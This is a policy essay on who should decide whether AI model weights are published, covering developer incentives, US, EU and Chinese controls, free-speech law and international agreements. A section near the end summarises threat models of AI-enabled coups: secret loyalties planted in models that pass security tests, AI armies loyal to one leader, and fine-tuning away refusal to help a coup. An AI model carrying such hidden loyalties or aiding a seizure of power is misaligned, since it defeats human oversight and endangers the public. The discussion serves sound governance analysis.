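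Suppose opening a model would bring benefits worth 10 to its developer and 30 to other people. There is a 10% chance that it causes damage worth 1,000, and the developer would pay 2% of that. The developer's expected cost is only 2, so it gains 8 on average by opening the model. But for society, the expected damage is 100 and the benefits are only 40. The developer would have a financial reason to keep the model closed only if it expected to pay more than 10% of the damage.

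Commercial incentives can also make a company too cautious. Even if the same model were harmless, a developer that earned 15 from selling access would keep it closed, because it would lose 5 by opening the model and most of the benefits would go to others. Companies that make their money from closed models therefore have a reason to exaggerate danger, and those that use free models to attract customers have a reason to play it down, whether or not the models are safe to open.

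The developers' policies do not remove this conflict. For a model at the critical level, Meta promises tighter control of the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It may also consider factors outside its framework in its final decision. A company has contracts with its customers and duties to its shareholders, but people who never use the model generally have no say in the decision, even though a biological attack could kill them too.

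### No common standard

Developers' decisions are hard to compare because there is no common standard. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. In its main example, from 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, outperformed Opus 4 on combined benchmarks.

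The example shows how differently the companies behaved, but not that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4. Those benchmarks measured general ability, and the Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that they did not match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk.

The report found similar gaps at Mistral, a French developer known for its open models, which had published a framework for moderating what users type but no plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities. Even when companies had fuller frameworks, outsiders could not verify whether they followed them or whether the frameworks worked. Meta has since committed to publishing a safety report for each major release, an improvement on its practice with Llama 4.

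To reduce the reliance on individual companies, the Centre for Future Generations proposes dividing the work among three groups:

- Developers and their funders would build the models and invest in safeguards.
- AI safety institutes and specialists, in biosecurity for example, would assess the models and set the danger thresholds.
- Governments and other public institutions would regulate the models' use and prepare society for the risks.

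If a model exceeds the thresholds but still has clear scientific value, the developer would offer downloads only to verified researchers. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already restrict access in a similar way. Researchers could also work with a model in a controlled environment without receiving its weights.

Separating the people who set a threshold from those who profit by passing it is a sensible reform, and specialists could notice dangers that AI engineers would miss. But the safety institutes have different priorities, as the report says, and a developer can ignore the standards as long as they are voluntary.

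The proposal for verified downloads is weaker because any one recipient can leak the weights. The first Llama's weights leaked after Meta gave them to approved researchers. A controlled environment is much safer for a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, though researchers would have less freedom to modify the model.

### Anthropic's call for mandatory tests

In July 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, asked for a rule that would limit its own discretion. Its statement, published by Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

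He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and governments to act against industrial-scale distillation. He supported mandatory safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei thinks people should test whether open models are more dangerous rather than assume the answer. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer. He accepts that the tests would have to be global, which would require China's cooperation. He thinks China might agree because it too has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons.

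His critics think the policy serves Anthropic's business. The statement appeared three days after 77 organisations signed the industry letter defending open models, according to PPC Land, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that keep competitors out.

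The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds it odd that AI companies object to others learning from their models' answers, after being sued for training on allegedly pirated books. It also argues that Anthropic's concern about China is not really about safety, since the company sells its models to the American government and for use in defence. It points out that the July attack on Hugging Face involved closed models.

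These criticisms have some force. Action against distillation would benefit Anthropic directly by making its models harder to copy. But mandatory tests would also apply to Anthropic, and a company that wanted only to hurt its competitors could have asked for tests of open models alone. Amodei's argument about biological weapons may be right even if Anthropic would profit from people accepting it.

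The effect on competition would depend on how the tests were designed. A worst-case evaluation measures an open model's danger better than examining the released version does. But it gives closed developers an advantage, because a closed model with the same dangerous knowledge may pass if its developer monitors users. So neither Anthropic nor a company that depends on open models should design the tests alone.

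In his statement, Amodei does not say who would run the tests or whether a developer could still publish a model that failed them. If so, mandatory testing would give the public better information but leave the decision with the developer.

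## Governments as deciders

A developer needs permission to publish a model only if a government with authority over the company requires it. As of late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union does. China requires exporters to register some technology transfers beforehand and has proposed licences. The table below separates laws from plans and press reports, which people often discuss as if they were law.

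| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| US export rule on model weights | Rescinded before it took effect | Exempted published weights |
| US order on two Anthropic models | Revoked within weeks | Covered closed models only |
| US government testing of new models | Voluntary | Reportedly exempts open-weight models |
| US power to block or shut down unsafe models | Bills and drafts in Congress | Could stop a release if Congress passed it |
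| EU AI Act | Law, with enforcement of its rules on general models since August 2026 | Sets duties for developers but requires no advance permission |
| Chinese registration of technology exports | In force since 16 October 2026 | Exporters must register covered transfers |
| Chinese export licences for the weights of powerful models | Draft | Would give open releases automatic licences |

### American controls on closed models

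In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the models of the time, but did not rule out restricting later ones. It wanted the government to collect evidence about risks, compare it with thresholds, and act if a model crossed one. During the agency's consultation, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) had argued that open models increase competition and that the Constitution limits the government's power to stop their publication.

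Monitoring was a reasonable response to weak evidence. But a release can't be undone, so monitoring protects people only if the government has a threshold for acting and the legal power to act before a dangerous model arrives. The US government has neither. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that it has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

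The Biden administration came closest in January 2025 with an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule's broad exemption for published weights. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in China, but not to publish them for everyone, including that customer. Officials thought the benefits of open models still outweighed the risks. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and has not replaced it.

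In June 2026 the same administration restricted closed models without warning. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. By early July the Commerce Department had revoked its order to Anthropic, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen (深圳市商务发展促进中心, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, 2026).

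The order took effect at once because Anthropic still controlled the models. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the weights if it had published them. The same limit would apply to a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

The order also gave businesses a reason to prefer open models, since no government can suddenly take them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, Dawn reports. The order can explain only a little of that drop, because it came near the end of the period and many customers were already switching to save money.

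### Washington after Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights eleven days later. In response, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring advanced Nvidia chips illegally and of distilling American models. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "open source is not open season on American IP" and said sanctions were possible. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that the United States was politicising trade and stigmatising Chinese companies on groundless pretexts.

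Few of these complaints concern what a criminal could do with the weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the more plausible American case against Chinese open models is about trade. It criticises Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, for claiming both that the best closed models remain far more valuable than free ones and that free models will destroy the investment needed to build the best closed ones. If customers still pay for the best models, free ones do not much threaten that investment. Sanctions might be a suitable penalty for theft, but they would not make K3 less useful to the hackers who already have it.

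On 4 August, White House officials told American AI companies that open-weight models from Chinese rivals would not have to undergo government testing under a new safety framework, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government had not published the framework, and testing was voluntary even for American companies.

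The exemption matters less for models that are already public, because the government can download and test them without anyone's consent. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites a joint US–UK analysis which found that K3 was well behind the top American models at offensive hacking, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. But testers can affect the decision to publish a model only if they see it beforehand, and a Chinese company has no obvious reason to show an unreleased model to the American government.

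Exempting American developers' open-weight models from safety review would be hard to defend, because a company could then avoid review by choosing the one kind of release that it cannot reverse. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, though it calls a ban on these models a terrible idea.

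Several proposals in Congress go further. A September draft of a Senate bill would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*).

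In November two Republican House committee chairmen recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). Officials were also considering whether to make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her version would require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits of AI systems that help build new models. A group of business leaders wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

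None of these proposals was law at the start of December. To cover open models, a law would have to let a regulator act after training but before publication, so the proposals' wording will matter a great deal.

### Are weights speech?

Any American law that made developers ask permission to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent is a case about encryption from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules then covered encryption, and the State Department refused him permission to publish either the program or the paper that explained it. According to an essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, a federal court held that both were speech. An appeals court agreed but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the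 government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

Programmers write source code like Snuffle partly to explain ideas to other programmers, but nobody can read ideas in a model's weights, which are trillions of numbers produced by a training procedure. The essay on Snuffle therefore argues against a general right to publish weights. Another essay in Lawfare disagrees. It argues that language models are "pure speech", because developers build them out of human expression, and that courts should apply their most demanding test, which would require the government to show a compelling reason for a restriction and limit no more speech than necessary.

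Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between the two. ChatGPT might tell a user that Paul was the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so it is unclear whose speech that is. But the essay also says that some laws about weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

Even if courts decide that weights are speech, they might uphold a narrow restriction. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. A rule against publishing models that exceed a set level of ability with biological weapons could be defended on similar grounds. A ban on every Chinese model would be harder to defend this way because it would also cover harmless models.

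No court has settled whether model weights are speech, so Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. This is sensible even for people who think weights are not speech, because the protections would reduce the chance that a court strikes down the whole law just when the government needs it.

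### What the European Union can do

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers have to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data, and document their models for regulators and for businesses that build on them.

Open models get a partial exemption. If the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, the developer does not have to prepare the documentation but still has to meet the two other requirements. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if some users need a separate commercial agreement. Meta requires one from large companies that sell access to Muse Spark Open, so that model probably gets no exemption.

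The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose this risk, and the Commission can designate others. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are the same for open and closed models.

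Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model.

These powers are strong when the model is closed, but recalling an open model would not delete anyone's private copy. It would only end downloads from the developer and possibly stop European companies from selling products based on the model. The most useful part of the Act for open models is therefore the duty to assess and reduce risks, because a developer that expects a large fine for neglecting it has a reason to do the work before publication. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a developer that judges its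 own model safe can publish it in the EU.

### China's draft controls

China has more ways to stop a release. Webster thinks the government could do so through law or by other means, and so must have considered the risks of K3 and earlier open models acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies customers and goodwill abroad, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. He also suggests that Beijing can wait, because American models are about six months ahead and any extraordinary danger will probably appear in them first.

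In early July 2026, according to press reports, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. The Wire China reports that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, according to Cheung and Wang. About ten days later, President Xi Jinping called in a speech for more open-source AI, but also for security and control. Webster reads the speech as evidence that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against security and control.

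Chinese scholars have proposed a compromise that would control models in tiers. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of ordinary models should only have to file paperwork. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally not open technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may open, such as those whose weights would help someone make biological weapons. State media have explained the idea to the public, but it is not law.

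On 16 October the Commerce Ministry published draft changes to China's list of controlled technologies, adding 23 in AI. The draft would ban exports of technology for writing and altering malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export technology for finding software flaws with AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a licence would also be necessary to export the weights and core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions:

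- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

Press accounts differ on the details. According to The Straits Times, the size condition applies to models trained on "important data", a legal term for data whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

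No released Chinese model met the first condition in October 2026, and only four met the second, including Kimi K3. The largest training runs in China used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of the Chinese one. The condition on size exists partly because many Chinese models use only a small share of their weights for each token of text. One of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion weights, but judging by its name, only 95 billion are active at a time. By the usual estimate of six calculations per active weight per token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, compared with about 7 trillion if the model used all its weights.

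A developer could still avoid the second condition by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights. The top-ten condition is harder to avoid but also vaguer, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count. This condition could cover a model that is merely popular, and a model's ranking would often be known only after release.

#### Automatic licences

The draft's exceptions make it less of an obstacle to open models than it first appears. The ministry says in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) that open-source releases would get automatic licences, so companies could export almost as soon as they had reported. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rule becomes final. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps and APIs.

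China would treat a transfer of weights as an export and leave access to hosted models alone. This is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which treated hosted access as an export while the United States had no rule against publishing weights.

The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that Beijing has built a way to stop exports but promises not to use it for now. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* reaches a similar conclusion. If that is right, the automatic licence deserves the most attention, because the ministry could make it slower or conditional without writing a new law. Under the current automatic licence, officials are told about a release but do not have to judge whether the model is safe.

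The ministry was due to take comments on the draft until 15 November, but the duty to register exports took effect immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases, according to a state-television account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

#### What the companies did next

Ding and Anderson link the draft to Alibaba's decision to keep its newest flagship Qwen model closed, and to the weaker hacking capabilities of Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft was not yet law when the companies acted.

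The draft is a likely cause in the case of hacking skills, since its strictest rule bans malicious code. But Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm. The connection is weaker for Alibaba, which sells cloud services and so has a good reason to close a model whether or not the government wants it to. It kept its best Qwen 3.6 model closed earlier in the year, which Webster thinks was probably for business reasons, and went back to publishing top models with Qwen 3.8.

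These examples suggest that a state can influence releases by showing what it might forbid. This method is quick, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company held back a model because of danger, profit or a conversation with an official.

### Where a state can still act

A government can intervene at several points, and they differ in how much they can achieve after people have copied a model.

| Point of control | Who has to obey | What control can achieve after the weights are public |
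|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer | Nothing for that model, though it can stop the next one |
| Hosting | Download sites and cloud companies | Makes copies harder to find and large models harder to run |
| Business use | Companies and public bodies | Keeps the model out of law-abiding organisations |
| Chips | Chipmakers and data centres | Limits who can run large models or train their successors |

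A government can fully prevent a model's spread only by stopping its publication. Licences that allow publication under conditions do not fit open models well. An article in Just Security observes that a model would no longer be open if its developer had to check who each recipient was. The article also notes that export controls do little about misuse at home, and recommends deciding model by model. For a dangerous open model, a government's realistic options are therefore to permit publication, perhaps after a delay, or to refuse it.

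Controls on hosting would mainly affect people who make little effort to get around them. Some American politicians want to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Liability would matter most for the largest models, which few people can run without renting computers. But a small model fits on a laptop, and a foreign cloud company may not care about American liability.

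Restrictions on business use are easier to enforce, because companies have contracts, auditors and something to lose. These restrictions can protect a power station from a model that leaks data or contains a hidden flaw, but as Amodei argued, they do not stop attackers. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

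It is also hard to say which models such a ban would cover. People have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face alone, and the American company Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on one of Moonshot's. A government would have to decide whether an American product built on Chinese weights counts as a Chinese model.

Chips are physical objects, so governments can count them and inspect the data centres that hold them. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule meant to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. But the controls may have made Chinese models more open as well as weaker, because Chinese companies that lack the chips to serve many customers have more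 reason to publish their weights and let others run the models. According to another article in Just Security, export controls can gain time but cannot determine who leads once open models and their modified versions have spread across the world.

### When one state refuses and another permits

A government's refusal to allow a release protects people until someone in another country publishes an equally dangerous model. Refusal therefore achieves most in the country whose developers would otherwise publish first. For most open models, that has recently been China, so the Chinese government could delay the spread of a new ability more than the US government could. But it would not control the outcome for long, because companies elsewhere also support open models. Meta published Muse Spark Open the day before the Chinese draft appeared, and Mistral in France still promotes open models.

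Governments also share some of companies' bad incentives. Suppose three countries each have a developer with a different dangerous model. Releasing a model brings its home country benefits worth 30, such as export sales and influence, and causes damage worth 60, spread equally across the three countries. A government that counts only its own people's gains and losses weighs a benefit of 30 against damage of 20, so it permits the release. If all three governments do this, each country gains 30 but suffers damage of 60, so all three would have been better off permitting none of the releases.

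A government takes more of the damage into account than a company does, because it cares about all its citizens. That may be enough for a danger that stays mostly within its borders, but it is not enough for a pandemic, which also harms people in other countries.

Since October, Beijing has begun to restrict AI for its own reasons. This gives some support to an essay in Lawfare that disputes a view held by many people in Washington, that the United States cannot risk having rules while China has none. But China's draft rules would still allow most open releases. The United States can reasonably infer that China takes some of the risks seriously, but not that China would block the same models the United States would.

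### What an agreement would need

The US and Chinese governments have few agreements on AI to build on so far, and none commits either of them to keep a model closed. They have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry has said it wants talks with other countries about the spread of AI technology and loss of control.

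A breach of an agreement on open weights would be unusually easy to prove, because every other government could download the forbidden model and show what it could do. But by then the harm would be under way, so the parties would have to notify each other before a release and let someone test the model while its weights were still secret. Since neither country will hand its best weights to the other, inspectors could run agreed tests on the developer's own computers and take away only the results. The developer would need to be sure that the inspectors were not copying the model, and the inspectors would need to be sure that they were testing the version the company meant to publish.

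The parties would also need common thresholds. The EU, China's draft and the abandoned American rule all base theirs on numbers of calculations, which are easy to write into a treaty but are a poor measure of danger. If the parties agreed on thresholds for particular abilities instead, governments would have to keep some test questions secret so that developers could not train their models to hide those abilities.

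Governments would be wise to begin with the risk of biological weapons. A pandemic would harm every country, and nearly all of them have already renounced such weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has no inspection system, so it is a better precedent for the rule than for enforcing it. Agreeing on hacking would be much harder, because governments hack one another and may not want to limit tools their own spies value.

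Other countries would eventually have to join, because a company that cannot publish in one country may move to another. Tech Policy Press raises the same problem about broad export controls in general. Countries without leading AI companies would want something in return for supporting restrictions, such as reliable access to closed models or help in running safe open ones. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and China's Commerce Ministry promises to make technology exports to members easier. Such a bargain could be offered through the organisation, or the organisation could give China another reason to keep exporting technology.

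### The case for state authority, and its limits

Governments have a better claim than developers to decide what risks a whole society should bear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts this while criticising the June order. At least in a democracy, officials can answer to voters or courts in a way that a company's safety committee does not. Beijing's draft was open to public comment, but Chinese citizens cannot vote out the people who will decide on it.

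Governments also know things about potential attackers that developers do not. Webster points out that a dangerous model becomes a threat only when someone has the skill, computing power and motive to use it. Although a company can measure what its model does, an intelligence agency is more likely to know whether a particular group has been looking for a virologist.

The June order shows how poorly a government can use that advantage. According to Transformer, an Amazon report on how to bypass a model's safeguards apparently prompted the order. The government had no formal test or threshold for deciding which models were too dangerous, so it might have decided differently on the same facts another time. It also used export law for a purpose the law was not designed for, and Anthropic's customers lost access to the models without an explanation they could check.

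Governments also risk being captured by the companies they regulate. Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves under government supervision. This would bring in expertise quickly but give companies a large say over reviews of their own models, and probably of their competitors'. Lau and colleagues report that in November President Trump personally pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, while his Commerce Department was responsible for controlling the company's exports. Such a government is unlikely to judge open models without considering who sells the chips to run them.

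Industrial policy is harder to separate from safety in China's draft. The Indian Express notes that the draft covers chip design and large computing clusters, which pose no direct risk of misuse. The list it would amend has often protected technologies in which China leads. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the earlier addition of battery manufacturing as a sign of confidence in that lead. The American bill that promotes domestic open models and advertises the dangers of Chinese ones has similarly mixed aims. A simple test for such mixed aims is whether a rule would treat equally capable American and Chinese models alike.

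The last common objection is that governments are too slow. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said that a regulatory system would be obsolete within 48 hours. He exaggerates, but the EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Open models caught up with closed ones repeatedly in those years. The June order was fast partly because it skipped the tests, reasons and hearings that make a decision fair.

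A legislature could get some of both by dividing the work with an agency. The law would name the dangers, set out the procedure and apply it to models from every country. The agency would update the tests and have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to rule on each model above a threshold. Thirty days is about a quarter of the current lag between closed and open models, so the wait would set careful developers back somewhat, but they would not lose their place in the market if rivals faced the same wait.

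The law would have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the developer may then publish, an overworked agency could let through a model that nobody has examined. If the developer must keep waiting, officials could block a model forever by doing nothing. American courts faced a similar problem with film censorship, and since 1965 the Supreme Court has required censors to approve a film quickly or go to court and prove their case. The same rule would suit model weights, with a judge able to order them kept unpublished during a short hearing, because a court can lift that order later but cannot recall published weights.

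## The wider public as decider

Many companies say they democratise AI by publishing their models, usually meaning that more people can then use the technology. In politics, democracy means that people have a say in decisions that affect them. A company can open a model to everyone without giving anyone outside the company a say in that decision.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things AI companies mean by the phrase in its title. The last column of the table below applies this distinction to open weights.

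| Meaning | Aim | What publishing a model's weights contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people use AI | Helps people who have the hardware or can pay someone who does |
| Development | More people build and adapt AI | Helps a good deal, though people also need computing power and skills |
| Profits | The money from AI reaches more people | Lets other firms earn money from the model, but does not share out the developer's own profits |
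| Governance | More people influence decisions about AI | Nothing by itself |

More than 1,000 volunteers helped build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Their work widened AI development well beyond the staff of one company. Sharing profits takes other tools, such as taxes or the proposed Windfall Clause, under which a company would promise to give away part of its profits in any year when they exceeded, say, 1% of the world's economic output.

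Seger and colleagues think governance should come first, because spreading use, development or profits is good only if the people affected want it. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it, but others could use it to find new poisons. A few approved users could run the tool and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. A public that understood the danger might well prefer this to having the tool.

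Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, defended the company's decision to publish its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues point out that he was not discussing who should make such a decision. Stability AI was also unelected, and its decision affected people who had never heard of it. Similarly, anyone can download Meta's Muse Spark Open, but under Meta's framework, two of its own officials decide whether to approve a release.

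One person can also make a technique available to many more people without anyone asking the public whether they should have it. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique for imitating styles in AI-generated art because people might use it to mislead viewers. Within 11 days, someone had reproduced the technique for Stable Diffusion and published the result.

Publishing a model lets each person decide whether to use it, which is arguably democratic in itself. That argument works well for choices that mostly affect the person making them, such as whether to write letters with AI, but people who decide not to download a model may still be harmed by other people's use of it.

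Researchers are often vague about what they mean by "democratization". *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning that used the word. Of these, 75% had no stated goal, and the goal in the rest was mainly wider access and use.

Letting the public decide would not necessarily keep more models closed. An informed public might want a company to open a harmless model that the company would rather keep selling.

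### The argument from concentrated power

People who fear monopoly have a better reason to connect open weights with democracy. Their argument has three premises:

1. If AGI stays closed, a few companies or states will control it.
2. Publishing the weights would spread that control.
3. The world is safer when many people hold such power than when a few do.

If all three hold, there is a strong case for opening AGI even though some people will misuse it.

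*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter, makes a milder version of this argument, warning that dependence on a small number of closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". Microsoft's copy of the letter lists more than 200 signatories, while PPC Land reported 77 in July.

Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run their own models, while Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers. Meta and Mistral publish models, and many of the start-ups that signed build products on other companies' models. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they make money from closed models. They gave up little by signing, since the letter does not commit anyone to publish anything.

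The letter promises Americans greater control over technology, but describes that control as organisations keeping their own data, adapting models and avoiding dependence on one supplier. This benefits customers but gives citizens no influence over which models companies publish.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and his co-authors, describes a much more serious concentration of power. It explains how a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a state using AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

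Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to that leader would no longer need anyone's cooperation. A chief executive could order a company's AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. Those new systems might pass security tests and later control a country's military robots. Or a few people could keep the strongest model to themselves and use it to plan a coup or break into the army's machines. Davidson and his co-authors note that some past coups succeeded with just a few battalions.

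This supports the premise that closed AGI could put dangerous power in a few hands, although it depends on AI far more capable than today's. Davidson and his co-authors think the risk is significantly higher if one project leads the field, but still serious if several companies have similar models. Competition among closed developers would therefore reduce the danger but not eliminate it.

#### How far open weights would spread power

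Publishing weights would do little about an army of obedient machines, because the machines would follow their leader even if citizens had the same model. Publishing them would help somewhat with secret loyalties, since more people could check the model for them. But nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden loyalty, and outsiders would also need to know that the army was running the version they had examined.

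Open weights would help most against exclusive access, as long as the developer published its newest model. If it published only older ones, the gap between closed and open models could still be decisive. If AI systems made AI research ten times faster, a four-month lag would represent 40 months of progress at the old pace.

Publishing a model's weights would also undo one of the protections that Forethought recommends, training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Officers who had the weights could remove that refusal by fine-tuning without any company seeing it.

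People with identical weights do not have equal power, because they also need computers to run the model. Just holding the compressed weights of Kimi K3 takes seven chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and serving many people takes more. Anyone can rent the chips, but renters depend on the owners.

Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Suppose one company runs 10 million copies and a university can afford 100. Publication would let the university go from no copies to 100, but the company would still have 100,000 times as many. Bostrom had the same worry about shared algorithms.

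With a hundred copies, the university could still check the government's claims about what the model can do, or look for weaknesses in an election system before someone exploits them. Open weights would give citizens a good tool for scrutiny, but would probably not let them match a company or an army in a direct contest.

#### Whether it is safer to spread power

Opening AGI would reduce the danger from the few people who control it and increase the danger from everyone else. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the leaders of the only company with AGI use it to seize power. Suppose, generously, that opening the model removes this danger completely. Opening it also gives the model to a million people capable of using it for a catastrophic attack. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 63%.

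Defenders would have the model too. To bring the chance of a catastrophe down to 5%, they would have to stop about 95% of the attempts. That may be possible with hacking but is much harder to imagine with pandemics.

These numbers are invented, and the two catastrophes may not be equally bad. Forethought warns that people who took power with AI might keep it indefinitely. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be far worse than a pandemic should accept a higher risk of a pandemic to avoid tyranny, but still needs evidence that opening the model would prevent it.

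The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights, but argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable if a test on an unreleased model counts as a demonstration, but not if people have to suffer the harm first.

### Spreading power without publishing weights

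To prevent exclusive access, Forethought recommends that developers share AI capabilities with several independent parties, and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. Neither step requires publishing the models. Parliaments, courts, auditors, opposition parties and newspapers could all use the strongest model to check what the people in charge tell them.

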